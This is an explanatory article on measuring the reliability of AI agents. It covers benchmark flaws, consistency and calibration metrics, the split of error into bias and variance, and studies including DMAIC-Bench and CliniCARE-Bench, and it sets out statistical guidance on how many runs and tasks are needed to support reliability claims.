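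*Veritas* (2026) found that τ²-bench can produce false passes. In 24 airline tasks, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, and the marking program doesn't check which tools the agent used, so an agent that does nothing would pass. For example, if a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, an agent that checks the booking and refuses should pass, but so would one that crashed before looking anything up. An easy way to find this fault is to run a do-nothing agent on every task.

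### When a failure counts against competence

A failure is evidence that a model lacks a procedure only if it meets several conditions:

1. The task has a right answer, and the key agrees with it.
2. The instructions ask for the same thing that the marking program checks.
3. The model made an actual mistake, and did not merely stop early or use the wrong format.
4. Occasional slips in single steps are not enough to explain how often it fails.
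5. It still fails after the tester removes the most likely obstacle, for example by supplying the current state at every step.

The collapse at eight disks meets the first two conditions, and the early illegal moves suggest that it usually meets the third. The fourth is doubtful, since a step accuracy a little above 99% would produce much the same curve. The collapse probably doesn't meet the fifth, because a small model handled single moves well when MAKER supplied the strategy and the position. The collapse is therefore good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not carry out the procedure unaided, but weak evidence that they had not learned it.

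Gemini's trouble with five pairs and a boat for three more likely reflects a missing ability, because the puzzle has a solution and length doesn't seem to be the problem. That ability would be working out a sequence of crossings, since nobody had given the model a procedure to follow. If it still failed when the prompt included a correct method and an up-to-date list of who was on each bank, that would suggest it also couldn't reliably follow the method.

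## Do more capable models behave more reliably?

Models now complete much longer tasks than they did two years ago, but that doesn't show they behave more reliably. Rabanser and colleagues compared models from a two-year period and concluded that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. They cite an earlier warning by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). Ten of the 15 models Rabanser and colleagues tested came out after 2024, so the claim in that title needs to be checked against newer models.

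### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark was the cleaned set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The other was GAIA, 165 questions with short factual answers that an agent finds by searching the web, reading files or running code. People get more than 90% of GAIA right.

Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, made tools fail, or changed the format of the tools' data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o read the record of the run to look for broken rules. This gave twelve measures:

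| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take actions in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, changed formats or rewording, divided by accuracy before |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches accuracy (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a score that combines the two |
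| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how much harm it does when it breaks one |

Rabanser and colleagues report that recent models are better calibrated and break fewer rules, but are little more consistent. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Rewording prompts still lowered many models' accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, though the comparison counts models as smaller if companies offer them as fast and cheap, not by their parameter counts.

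Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, gives scores averaged over the two benchmarks. The least accurate agent gets 16.7% of tasks right and has an overall reliability of 0.69. The most reliable agent scores 0.87 and gets 74.6% right. The 0.18 difference in reliability is smaller than the difference in accuracy, but it covers more than half the distance from 0.69 to the maximum score of 1. Robustness had little room to improve because the less accurate agent already scored 0.92. More than three quarters of the difference in reliability comes from predictability, which rises from 0.43 to 0.84.

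The models added in 2026 are all clearly more accurate than earlier ones. On GAIA, however, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. The dashboard has no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

### An agent can be consistent by always failing

Rabanser and colleagues' claim that their measures are independent of accuracy is only partly true. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is a task's success rate, so repeated failure raises the score as much as repeated success. A task with a 10% success rate contributes 0.64, the same as one with a 90% success rate.

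On Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* page, the three agents with the best overall consistency were right only 20% to 35% of the time. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on hard GAIA questions than on easy ones, probably because they kept failing the hard ones.

High accuracy also raises the minimum possible consistency. An agent with average accuracy a has a consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.96 at 99% accuracy.

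Measuring consistency with few runs also inflates the score. Suppose an agent succeeds at random half the time, so its true consistency is 0. In five runs, it will split 3 to 2 about 62.5% of the time (scoring 0.04), split 4 to 1 about 31% of the time (scoring 0.36), and get five identical results about 6% of the time (scoring 1). Its average score is 0.2. In general, if the true consistency is C, five runs give a score of 0.2 + 0.8C on average, which is too high unless the agent is perfectly consistent.

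### The correction

An earlier version of the measure had a worse problem. Princeton's *Methodology* page gave the formula as 1 minus the ratio of the runs' sample variance to p(1 − p), with negative results counted as 0. The sample variance divides by one less than the number of runs. With four successes in five runs, the sample variance is 0.2 and p(1 − p) is 0.16, so the ratio is 1.25 and the score is −0.25, which counts as 0. Every other mix of successes and failures in five runs gives the same ratio, so an agent that succeeded four times scored no better than one that succeeded three times. After four readers pointed out the mistake, the team replaced the formula with (2p − 1)², which gives 0.36 for four successes out of five.

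The sample variance can't fully explain the old formula's scores of 0, although Princeton gives it as the cause. With the ordinary variance, the ratio would have been 1 for every split, and the score would still have been 0. The new formula works because it divides by 0.25, the largest variance that any pass-or-fail task can have. That number is the same for all agents, so the formula doesn't remove the effect of accuracy. The paper's appendix still describes the measure as adjusted for the variance possible "at a given accuracy level".

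The dashboard's figures allow a rough adjustment. For each agent, the table compares outcome consistency with the lowest score that five runs would give on average at that agent's accuracy. The last column shows where the agent's score falls on a scale from that minimum, set to 0, up to 1. An agent with the same success rate on every task would get 0, and an agent that either always solves or always fails any given task would get 1.

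| Accuracy | Agents | Outcome consistency | Lowest expected at that accuracy | Position between the two limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–28% | 3 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 44–53% | 5 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 62–71% | 3 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 75–80% | 4 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

After the adjustment, the four most accurate agents are clearly the most consistent and the weakest agents are the least, whereas the unadjusted figures show the weakest agents as more consistent than the middling ones. The adjusted figures are approximate because averaging each agent's accuracy over two benchmarks makes the minimum slightly too low. Still, they suggest that the best models' consistency has improved by more than their accuracy alone would require.

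The test may also have put newer models at a disadvantage. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero to remove random sampling, but the reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran with their defaults. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so they may have had a source of variation the older ones lacked. The effect could be small, though, because temperature zero did not make coding agents steadier in tests by Bjarnason and colleagues.

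### Better calibration without better self-knowledge

Calibration can also improve just because accuracy does. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence after every task. If it gets 16.7% of tasks right, its confidence is about 73 percentage points too high and its calibration score is 0.27. If a later version gets 80% right and still reports 90%, the gap is 10 points and the score is 0.90. The combined predictability score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, rises from 0.32 to 0.83. But because both versions report the same confidence on every task, users can't use it to decide which answers to check.

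Discrimination measures that second ability as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The dashboard's most accurate agent, with 80.0% of tasks right, scores only 0.54 on discrimination but 0.81 on predictability. The agent that always reports 90% confidence would score slightly higher than that on predictability.

This doesn't explain all of the improvement in calibration. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent Claude models were better calibrated than others, and that Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, which a fixed high confidence can't explain. On τ-bench, though, nearly all the models were badly overconfident. For most, keeping only the most confident answers raised accuracy no more than keeping a random selection.

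The evidence that more capable models break fewer rules is stronger. The least accurate agent completed 67% of tasks without a violation, compared with 94% to 99% for the four most accurate. This measure isn't independent of accuracy either, because the most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which often also fails the task. The best agents differed widely in how severe their remaining violations were. A language model checked for violations, and the Claw-Eval tests showed that such a judge can miss many.

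### Tool faults and rewording

Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that models handle tool failures well but do worse when a request is rephrased. One reason may be that the tool test was easy. In the pseudocode in their appendix, 20% of tool calls fail at first, and the testing software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) survive all three retries, so an agent would get an error on about 2% of its calls. In about four out of five runs of ten calls, it would get no errors.

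That would help to explain why tool errors did more damage in Claw-Eval, although its measure, pass^3, is also stricter than average accuracy.

Rewording lowered accuracy more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues say this is probably because an airline agent has only a few sensible actions to choose from, while a small misreading can send a web search in the wrong direction. On the dashboard, agents keep 76% to 96% of their original accuracy after rewording. The range is 84% to 90% for the four most accurate agents and 83% to 91% for the three least accurate, so there is no sign that more accurate agents handle rewording better.

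GPT-4o reworded the requests, and some of the new versions change the task. One original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. In an example from a stronger setting than the main tests used, "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me---three total", which might not mean three checked bags. A fair test would need people to confirm that both requests in each pair mean the same thing.

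### Would a good enough model make these measures unnecessary?

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. Rabanser and colleagues say that only perfect accuracy would guarantee that a model is consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence. Current models are far from perfect accuracy, and researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

Two agents on the dashboard get 49.9% and 50.3% of tasks right, but their outcome consistency is 0.67 and 0.55. The contrast between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 on Thinkingbox's office tasks is much larger. The answer is therefore right for today's models on today's harder tests. But the measures gradually become redundant as accuracy rises, well before it reaches 100%. The outcome consistency of two agents at 99% accuracy can differ by no more than 0.04.

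Consistency also depends on the type of task. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's overall consistency is 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. This difference is larger than the one between the best and worst agents on the combined dashboard.

### Do errors become more random as models grow?

Consistency measures how much a model's results vary, but not whether its mistakes do. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the mistakes by splitting error into two parts:

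error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. If the right answer to a multiple-choice question is C, a model that answers B every time has only bias, while one that picks a different option on each run has mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

On a pass-or-fail task with success rate p, a success has an error of 0 and a failure has an error of 1, so the average error is 1 − p. The average result falls short of success by 1 − p, so bias² is (1 − p)². The variance is p(1 − p), so its share of the average error is p. Over many tasks, variance's share of the error equals the chance that a randomly chosen failed run would succeed if repeated.

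| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 10% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 90% |

A model that improves from 50% to 90% on a task therefore becomes more consistent by one measure and more "incoherent" by the other. Its total error falls, and most of the remaining error is the kind that another attempt would fix. Hägele and colleagues used a version of this calculation for unit tests in SWE-bench and a logarithmic version for multiple-choice questions.

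Researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family at least 30 times on most questions. On questions where the models reasoned for longer, a larger share of the error was random. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared runs of the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median had more random errors than shorter runs, but about the same accuracy.

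This doesn't show that long reasoning causes random errors. A model may reason for longer because it is already unsure between several answers. In another of their results, giving models a larger reasoning budget made errors less random, which fits this explanation.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more systematic. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed the same or rose, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. The result for easy questions makes sense if larger models stop making random slips, and most of their remaining errors come from a fixed misunderstanding or a wrong answer key.

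Hägele and colleagues infer that the failures of future AI systems will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is a large extrapolation from 2025 models and a noisy trend in one model family, and not all newer models fit the prediction. From the Thinkingbox counts given earlier, variance accounts for at most 15% of GPT-6 Astra's error and at most 47% of Kimi-K3's, so when Astra fails a task, it usually fails that task again on repeated runs.

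### Failures that recur on every attempt

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng et al., 2026) found systematic failures of this kind in 13 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Its 97 tasks follow the procedures that engineers use to improve manufacturing, where each analysis depends on an earlier check. For example, an engineer has to check the measuring gauge before studying why parts vary in size. If the gauge accounts for more than 30% of the variation, the engineer should not continue, because the later analysis can't be trusted.

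Many tasks come in matched versions with the same instructions but different data, so that the check passes in one and fails in the other. Models took the right next step 92% of the time when the check passed, but stopped or changed course only 19% of the time when it failed. In 174 cases, the model correctly reported the failing result, then ran the analysis that the result ruled out.

Repeating the task rarely helped. Each model had three attempts, and pass@3 was between 23% and 37%, so every model failed at least 63% of the tasks on all three. Between 10% and 29% of tasks succeeded all three times. By the (2p − 1)² formula, every model would have an outcome consistency of at least 0.76, a good score for agents that fail most of their work. (Three runs inflate the score even more than five do.)

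Overall ability made little difference to how models handled failed checks. Their average scores for the whole task ranged from 0.379 to 0.662, but none acted correctly on more than 25% of failed checks. Claude Opus 5 ranked below the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

The 19% figure comes from a strict rule under which a model failed if it ran the forbidden analysis at all, even if its report then disregarded the result. The models did much better, but still badly, when experts read a sample of reports and judged whether they relied on invalid evidence. The experts judged that 47% of the reports written after a failed check did, with a margin from 31% to 61%.

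Peng and colleagues then told the models that stopping for a good reason would count as finishing the task. Astra's accuracy on failed checks rose from 23% to 79%, so it must have been able to act on the results it computed. However, its accuracy on passed checks fell from 82% to 67% because it stopped more often when it should have continued. The change did not help DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which stayed at 23%. In a smaller trial, stating the rules for each check helped a DeepSeek model without making it stop too often, but made Astra much too cautious.

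### Where the studies disagree

Hägele and colleagues and Peng and colleagues disagree partly because they tested different kinds of tasks. A hard science question has several plausible answers, and small differences in a model's reasoning can lead to any of them. After a failed gauge check, the tempting mistake is always to continue to the next analysis. A model could therefore become more random on the first kind of task and stay just as systematic on the second.

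Rabanser and colleagues' finding that consistency has improved little is less secure than their finding that agents break fewer rules. It depends on a measure that gives agents credit for failing repeatedly, and the adjusted dashboard figures favour the most accurate agents. Rewording is the clearest case in which greater accuracy has brought no visible benefit, but nobody has yet published these measures for the strongest models of late 2026.

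## How can a test tell dependable execution from occasional success?

A useful test starts with a claim specific enough for the results to contradict. The shop agent, for example, has to check the customer's identity and the 30-day limit before it pays a refund. A testable claim is that it pays the right refund on at least 99% of requests covering up to 16 items and turns away at least 99% of impostors.

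Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose claims of this kind for banks. In their working draft, they ask a bank to state how much the agent does without approval, what setting it works in, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. Stating these conditions makes clear when the claim lapses, for example when the bank changes the model or gives the agent a new tool.

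### Does the score measure what its name promises?

Construct validity is how well a test's score supports claims about the ability the test is named after. If every customer in the refund test is genuine and every purchase is recent, the test mostly measures subtraction. The test also partly measures formatting if the marking program accepts only "72" and rejects "$72.00".

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts read the papers that introduced them. 78% of the papers defined the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, but experts disagree on nearly half of those definitions. Just over half the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

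The choice of test questions was often weak too. About 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain, and another 27% relied partly on such data. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers separately read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

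Another way to check validity is to compare benchmarks with each other. Two tests of reasoning should rank models in a similar order, and should agree more closely than a test of reasoning and a test of knowledge. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this on 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks labeled as testing different capabilities often agreed as closely as those labeled as testing the same one. In some cases, benchmarks with the same answer format agreed more closely than benchmarks with the same label.

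The capability tests may still measure different things. Children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, although a tape measure doesn't test vocabulary, and stronger models may likewise improve at reasoning and knowledge together. Even so, a model's high rank on a "reasoning" benchmark is poor evidence about reasoning in particular. A test of procedure-following therefore has to isolate that ability by changing one feature of the task at a time.

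### The parts of the test

| Part | For the refund agent | Wrong conclusion it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh instances | A program draws the prices, dates and customers and works out each refund | "It can work out refunds", when it remembers published answers |
| Changes that should not matter | The same request appears with new names and wording | "It knows the policy", when it depends on one phrasing |
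| A ladder of lengths | Customers return 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 items | "It can handle any order", when its routine fails beyond six items |
| Repeated runs | The agent attempts each request several times | "It solved this request, so it will solve it again" |
| Checks on the steps | The log must show an identity check before the payment | "It followed the policy", when it skipped the check and the customer happened to be genuine |
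| A pass mark set in advance | The shop fixes the number of runs and permitted failures before testing | "It passed", when the shop chose the standard after seeing the results |

The generator should include rare cases deliberately, for example by producing a fixed number of impostors, purchases from 29, 30 and 31 days ago, and requests that the agent should pass to a human. The tester can then weight the results by how common each case is in real use. Impostors are so rare that they barely affect this weighted average, so the shop's claim needs a separate figure for them.

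A test also needs questions with no definite answer, because answerable questions alone would hide a system's tendency to guess when it lacks the evidence to answer. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems, each a model with its scaffold, on 750 questions about real hospital records. In one kind of question, the system must decide whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. It can answer yes or no, or report that data is missing or that the evidence is medically ambiguous. When the record could not settle the question, the systems still answered yes or no 21% to 55% of the time. They wrongly declined to answer only 7% to 17% of the questions that the record could settle.

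The tester gives the agent orders of increasing length and compares each score with what small slips alone would produce. By the pᵗ formula, an agent that is 99% accurate on single items should get 85% of 16-item orders right. To get 99% of them right, it would need about 99.94% accuracy per item.

Checking the steps can change which system looks best. Chatrath and colleagues also counted a verdict as correct only if the system had avoided every shortcut that clinicians had prohibited. Under this rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 57.9%, but GPT-5.5's only from 76.1% to 71.3%. A language model judged whether the systems had taken shortcuts, and a panel of five judges disagreed on 16% of the criteria, so small differences in these figures mean little.

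One patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen, but nobody had tested it for infection, so the right answer was that data was missing. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite verdict anyway, and seven of those verdicts were that the patient had no infection. The three systems that gave the right answer met none of the criteria for a sound investigation, and one of them reported 0% confidence.

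Before testing any model, the tester should run a program that follows the policy exactly, another that takes a known shortcut, and a third that does nothing. If the first fails or either of the others passes, the test needs fixing.

### How many runs without a failure?

Suppose the agent's true success rate on one fixed task is just 99%. The chance that it completes n independent runs without a failure is 0.99ⁿ. To claim at least 99% with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough runs to bring that chance below 5%:

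n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure. For 99.9%, the tester needs 2,995. The number of runs required is about 3 divided by the failure rate the tester wants to rule out.

A tester can allow some failures in exchange for more runs:

| Success rate to claim, with 95% confidence | Runs with no failures | Runs with at most 1 failure | Runs with at most 2 failures |
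|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The longer tests are fairer to good agents. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs, but only a 3% chance of failing more than twice in 628.

The tester has to choose the row and column before starting. Otherwise, a tester who sees one failure in 299 runs could extend the test to 473 runs and wrongly claim the same confidence. Repeating the whole test causes a similar problem. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 99% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test by luck. If a developer tests 14 such versions, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass.

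These figures apply to one fixed task. The same calculation works for 299 different requests drawn at random from real use, with one run each. The result then describes average reliability across requests, so the agent could still fail every time on a rare kind of request.

### A thousand runs that are worth ninety-five

Now suppose the generator uses 50 templates, and the agent attempts each one 20 times. That makes 1,000 runs, but runs of the same template tend to succeed or fail together. A correlation of 0 would mean that knowing one result tells the tester nothing about another from the same template, and a correlation of 1 would mean that they always match. With M templates, N runs of each and a correlation of r, the runs carry as much information about the agent's average success rate as this many independent ones:

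MN / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000 / 10.5, or about 95. A correlation of this size would arise if the agent succeeded about 85% of the time on half the templates and 15% on the other half. Adding runs hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 100 independent ones. Spreading the 1,000 runs over more templates helps much more:

| Templates | Runs of each | Equivalent independent runs |
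|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 95 |
| 200 | 5 | 333 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

GPT-6 Astra gave mixed results on only 129 of Thinkingbox's 507 tasks, which implies a correlation of at least 0.7 between runs of the same task. Its 10,140 runs therefore predict its success on new tasks of the same kind less precisely than 700 independent runs would.

A worse mistake is to count parts of a single run as separate runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that entering unit tests instead of runs into the formula for pass@k inflates the score. A program that passes four of its ten unit tests gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, although the agent has made only one attempt and the program doesn't work.

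### Separating differences between tasks from differences between runs

A hierarchical model is a statistical model that treats runs as belonging to tasks instead of putting them all in one pool. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, divide the uncertainty in an average score into two parts:

variance of the average = B/M + W/(MN)

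B is the variance of the true success rates across tasks. W is the variance between runs of the same task, which is p(1 − p) for a task with success rate p, averaged over all tasks. More runs per task shrink only the second part, while more tasks shrink both. The correlation in the previous calculation is B / (B + W), so both methods give the same answer.

The tester doesn't know the true success rates, and the observed rates differ partly by luck. To estimate B, the tester takes the variance of the observed rates and subtracts the variance that random differences between runs would produce. This requires at least two runs per task, because the tester can't tell from a single run whether a failure was typical.

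Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the difference with 20 simulated tasks, each run 20 times. The average success rate was 48%. Pooling all 400 runs gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which suggests a true average between about 43% and 53%. The hierarchical calculation gave 7.3 points, which widens the range to about 34% to 63%. Almost all of that uncertainty came from having only 20 tasks. Even if the tester had known each task's success rate exactly, the standard error would still have been about 7.1 points.

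The wider range is right for predicting performance on new tasks. If the tester cares only about those 20 tasks, the uncertainty comes from the runs alone and the standard error is about 2 points. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the work the agent will do, and more runs can't correct for unrepresentative tasks.

### How many runs does it take to detect a difference?

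To compare two agents, a tester should give both the same tasks and look at the difference on each one. Suppose the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of d, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Extending the equation to two agents gives:

tasks needed = 7.85 × (V + (W₁ + W₂)/N) / d²

V is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the agents, W₁ and W₂ are the agents' variances between runs, and N is the number of runs per task for each agent. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

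For example, let the true difference be 5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, so V is 0.01. Let W be 0.1 for each agent:

| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Total runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660 | 660 |
| 5 | 157 | 785 |
| 20 | 63 | 1,260 |

Running each task once minimizes the total number of runs but requires the most tasks. Repeated runs make sense when tasks take a lot of work to write or when the tester also wants to measure consistency. Detecting a difference of 2 points instead of 5 takes more than six times as many tasks.

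On a fixed benchmark, a tester can only add runs to get a more precise score. In the coding tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, an agent's score on the same 500 problems had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points from run to run. To detect an improvement from 31% to 33%, a tester would need about two full runs of each agent if the standard deviation were 0.7 points, and about thirteen if it were 1.8. In practice the tester would need somewhat more, because the standard deviation has to be estimated from the same runs. The result would apply only to those 500 problems.

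Chatrath and colleagues compared 16 systems on 148 cases, with one run per case. Of the 120 pairs of systems, only 11 differed significantly at the 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about six. None remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

### Agreement is not correctness

Agreement and correctness need separate figures because a system can give the same wrong answer every time. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times on each of the 148 cases:

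| System | Average accuracy | Right all three times | Same verdict all three times | Same wrong verdict all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.7% | 64.2% | 79.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 60.8% | 76.4% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 63.5% | 77.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.3% | 59.5% | 78.4% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.6% | 48.0% | 68.9% | 20.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated answers matched each other slightly more often than GPT-5.5's, but all three were correct less often. Ranking the models by agreement alone would have put them in the wrong order, though differences this small could be due to chance.

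Asking three times and accepting only unanimous verdicts would raise Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy from 73% to 81%, but leave a fifth of the cases without a verdict. Depending on the system, between 48% and 64% of all wrong verdicts came from cases where all three runs gave the same wrong verdict, so repeating the question would not reveal those errors. In the remaining cases, at least one run disagreed, which would have warned the user. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that the systems are mostly "*stably* wrong rather than randomly wrong", but this is true of about half the errors.

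Some of the repeated errors may be faults in the answer key. Three models, working with the full criteria, decided most of the reference verdicts by majority vote. Clinicians checked a sample of these and agreed with the key in all 46 unanimous cases, but in only 18 of the 24 decided two to one. If that rate holds for all 183 split cases, clinicians would reject about 6% of the 750 reference verdicts. That is too few to explain all the repeated errors, although hard, undecidable questions make up a larger share of the 148 cases than of the full set.

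The three models that voted on the key, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, also have the three lowest rates of repeated error. They may be better, but the key may also favour their way of reading a record. An answer key written by clinicians would settle this.

### What an average can hide

An average score can hide a serious weakness. For example, a refund agent that scores 98% on amounts, 98% on dates, 98% on reworded requests and 26% on stopping impostors averages 80%, the same as an agent that scores 80% on all four. But the first agent pays about three in four impostors, while the second pays one in five.

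Hsu and colleagues would have the bank set a minimum for each measure before any runs and report the measures separately. Missing a safety minimum blocks the claim, however high the average. A buyer can still rank agents by first rejecting any that miss a minimum, then comparing the rest on whichever average matters most.

An average over tasks can also hide the tasks on which a model has got worse. Milletarì and Kundu used Thinkingbox to compare the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training. Its average success rate rose at all five companies, but its observed rate fell on 126 of the 507 tasks. Many of those falls are probably due to chance, since the observed rate on a task with an unchanged 50% success rate would typically move by about 16 points between two sets of 20 runs. A company that relied on one of those 126 tasks would still want to test it with more runs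 before switching to the new version.

Partial credit has a similar effect. In a small trial by Jiang and colleagues, a coding agent passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests on five software problems but fully solved only one. Five problems are too few to estimate the agent's ability, but the result shows how far the average share of tests passed can exceed the share of problems fully solved.

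### Cost, and training to the test

In the hospital-record tests, the average run cost $0.20 with GPT-5.4-mini and $2.05 with Claude Opus 5. At those prices, 299 runs of one task would cost about $60 with GPT-5.4-mini and $610 with Claude Opus 5. Running all 750 cases 20 times with Claude Opus 5 would cost more than $30,000, not counting the cost of judging the results.

A test that allows no failures can stop at the first one, so rejecting a weak agent usually takes few runs. Even an agent with a 95% success rate has about an even chance of failing within 14 runs. The tester can also match the effort to the risk. Under Hsu and colleagues' proposed scheme, a bank could describe its low-risk agents from documents and settings without running any tests, and pay for independent testing only for agents that could do more harm.

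Once a test influences sales, developers have a reason to train for it. Generating new test cases for each run prevents an agent from passing with memorised answers, but a developer who has the generator can produce a million refund requests and train on those. The trained agent may have learned this refund policy, so its score could still predict its work at this shop, but it would be much weaker evidence that the agent can follow a policy it has never seen.

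Hsu and colleagues suggest testing agents on hidden scenarios that change regularly. A tester could compare scores on public and hidden sets of matched difficulty, and treat a large gap as a sign of training to the test. However, outsiders can't find errors in hidden questions, and they found many of the wrong answers in τ-bench. Publishing each set after its last use would let them check it, but testers would have to write new scenarios.

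### What published evaluations report

A company can publish much of what such a test requires. Milletarì and Kundu, who work at Microsoft, reported average success rates with error margins for both versions of Qwen3.8-27B, the chances of at least one success and of repeated success, and how many tasks improved or got worse. The further training made success more repeatable but barely changed the share of tasks the model could solve at least once in 20 attempts.

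Benchmark reports often present a single best result without any measure of uncertainty. According to Hsu and colleagues, finance has no published standard for stating what an agent may do in a form that others can test.

Benchmarks in company releases may also partly measure something other than what they are meant to. Desai and colleagues found that recent commercial model releases often report BBQ-accuracy as their only benchmark of social bias. But it ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks, so a better score may partly reflect better reasoning. None of these works measures how common it is for developers to report repeated runs, error margins or pass marks set in advance.
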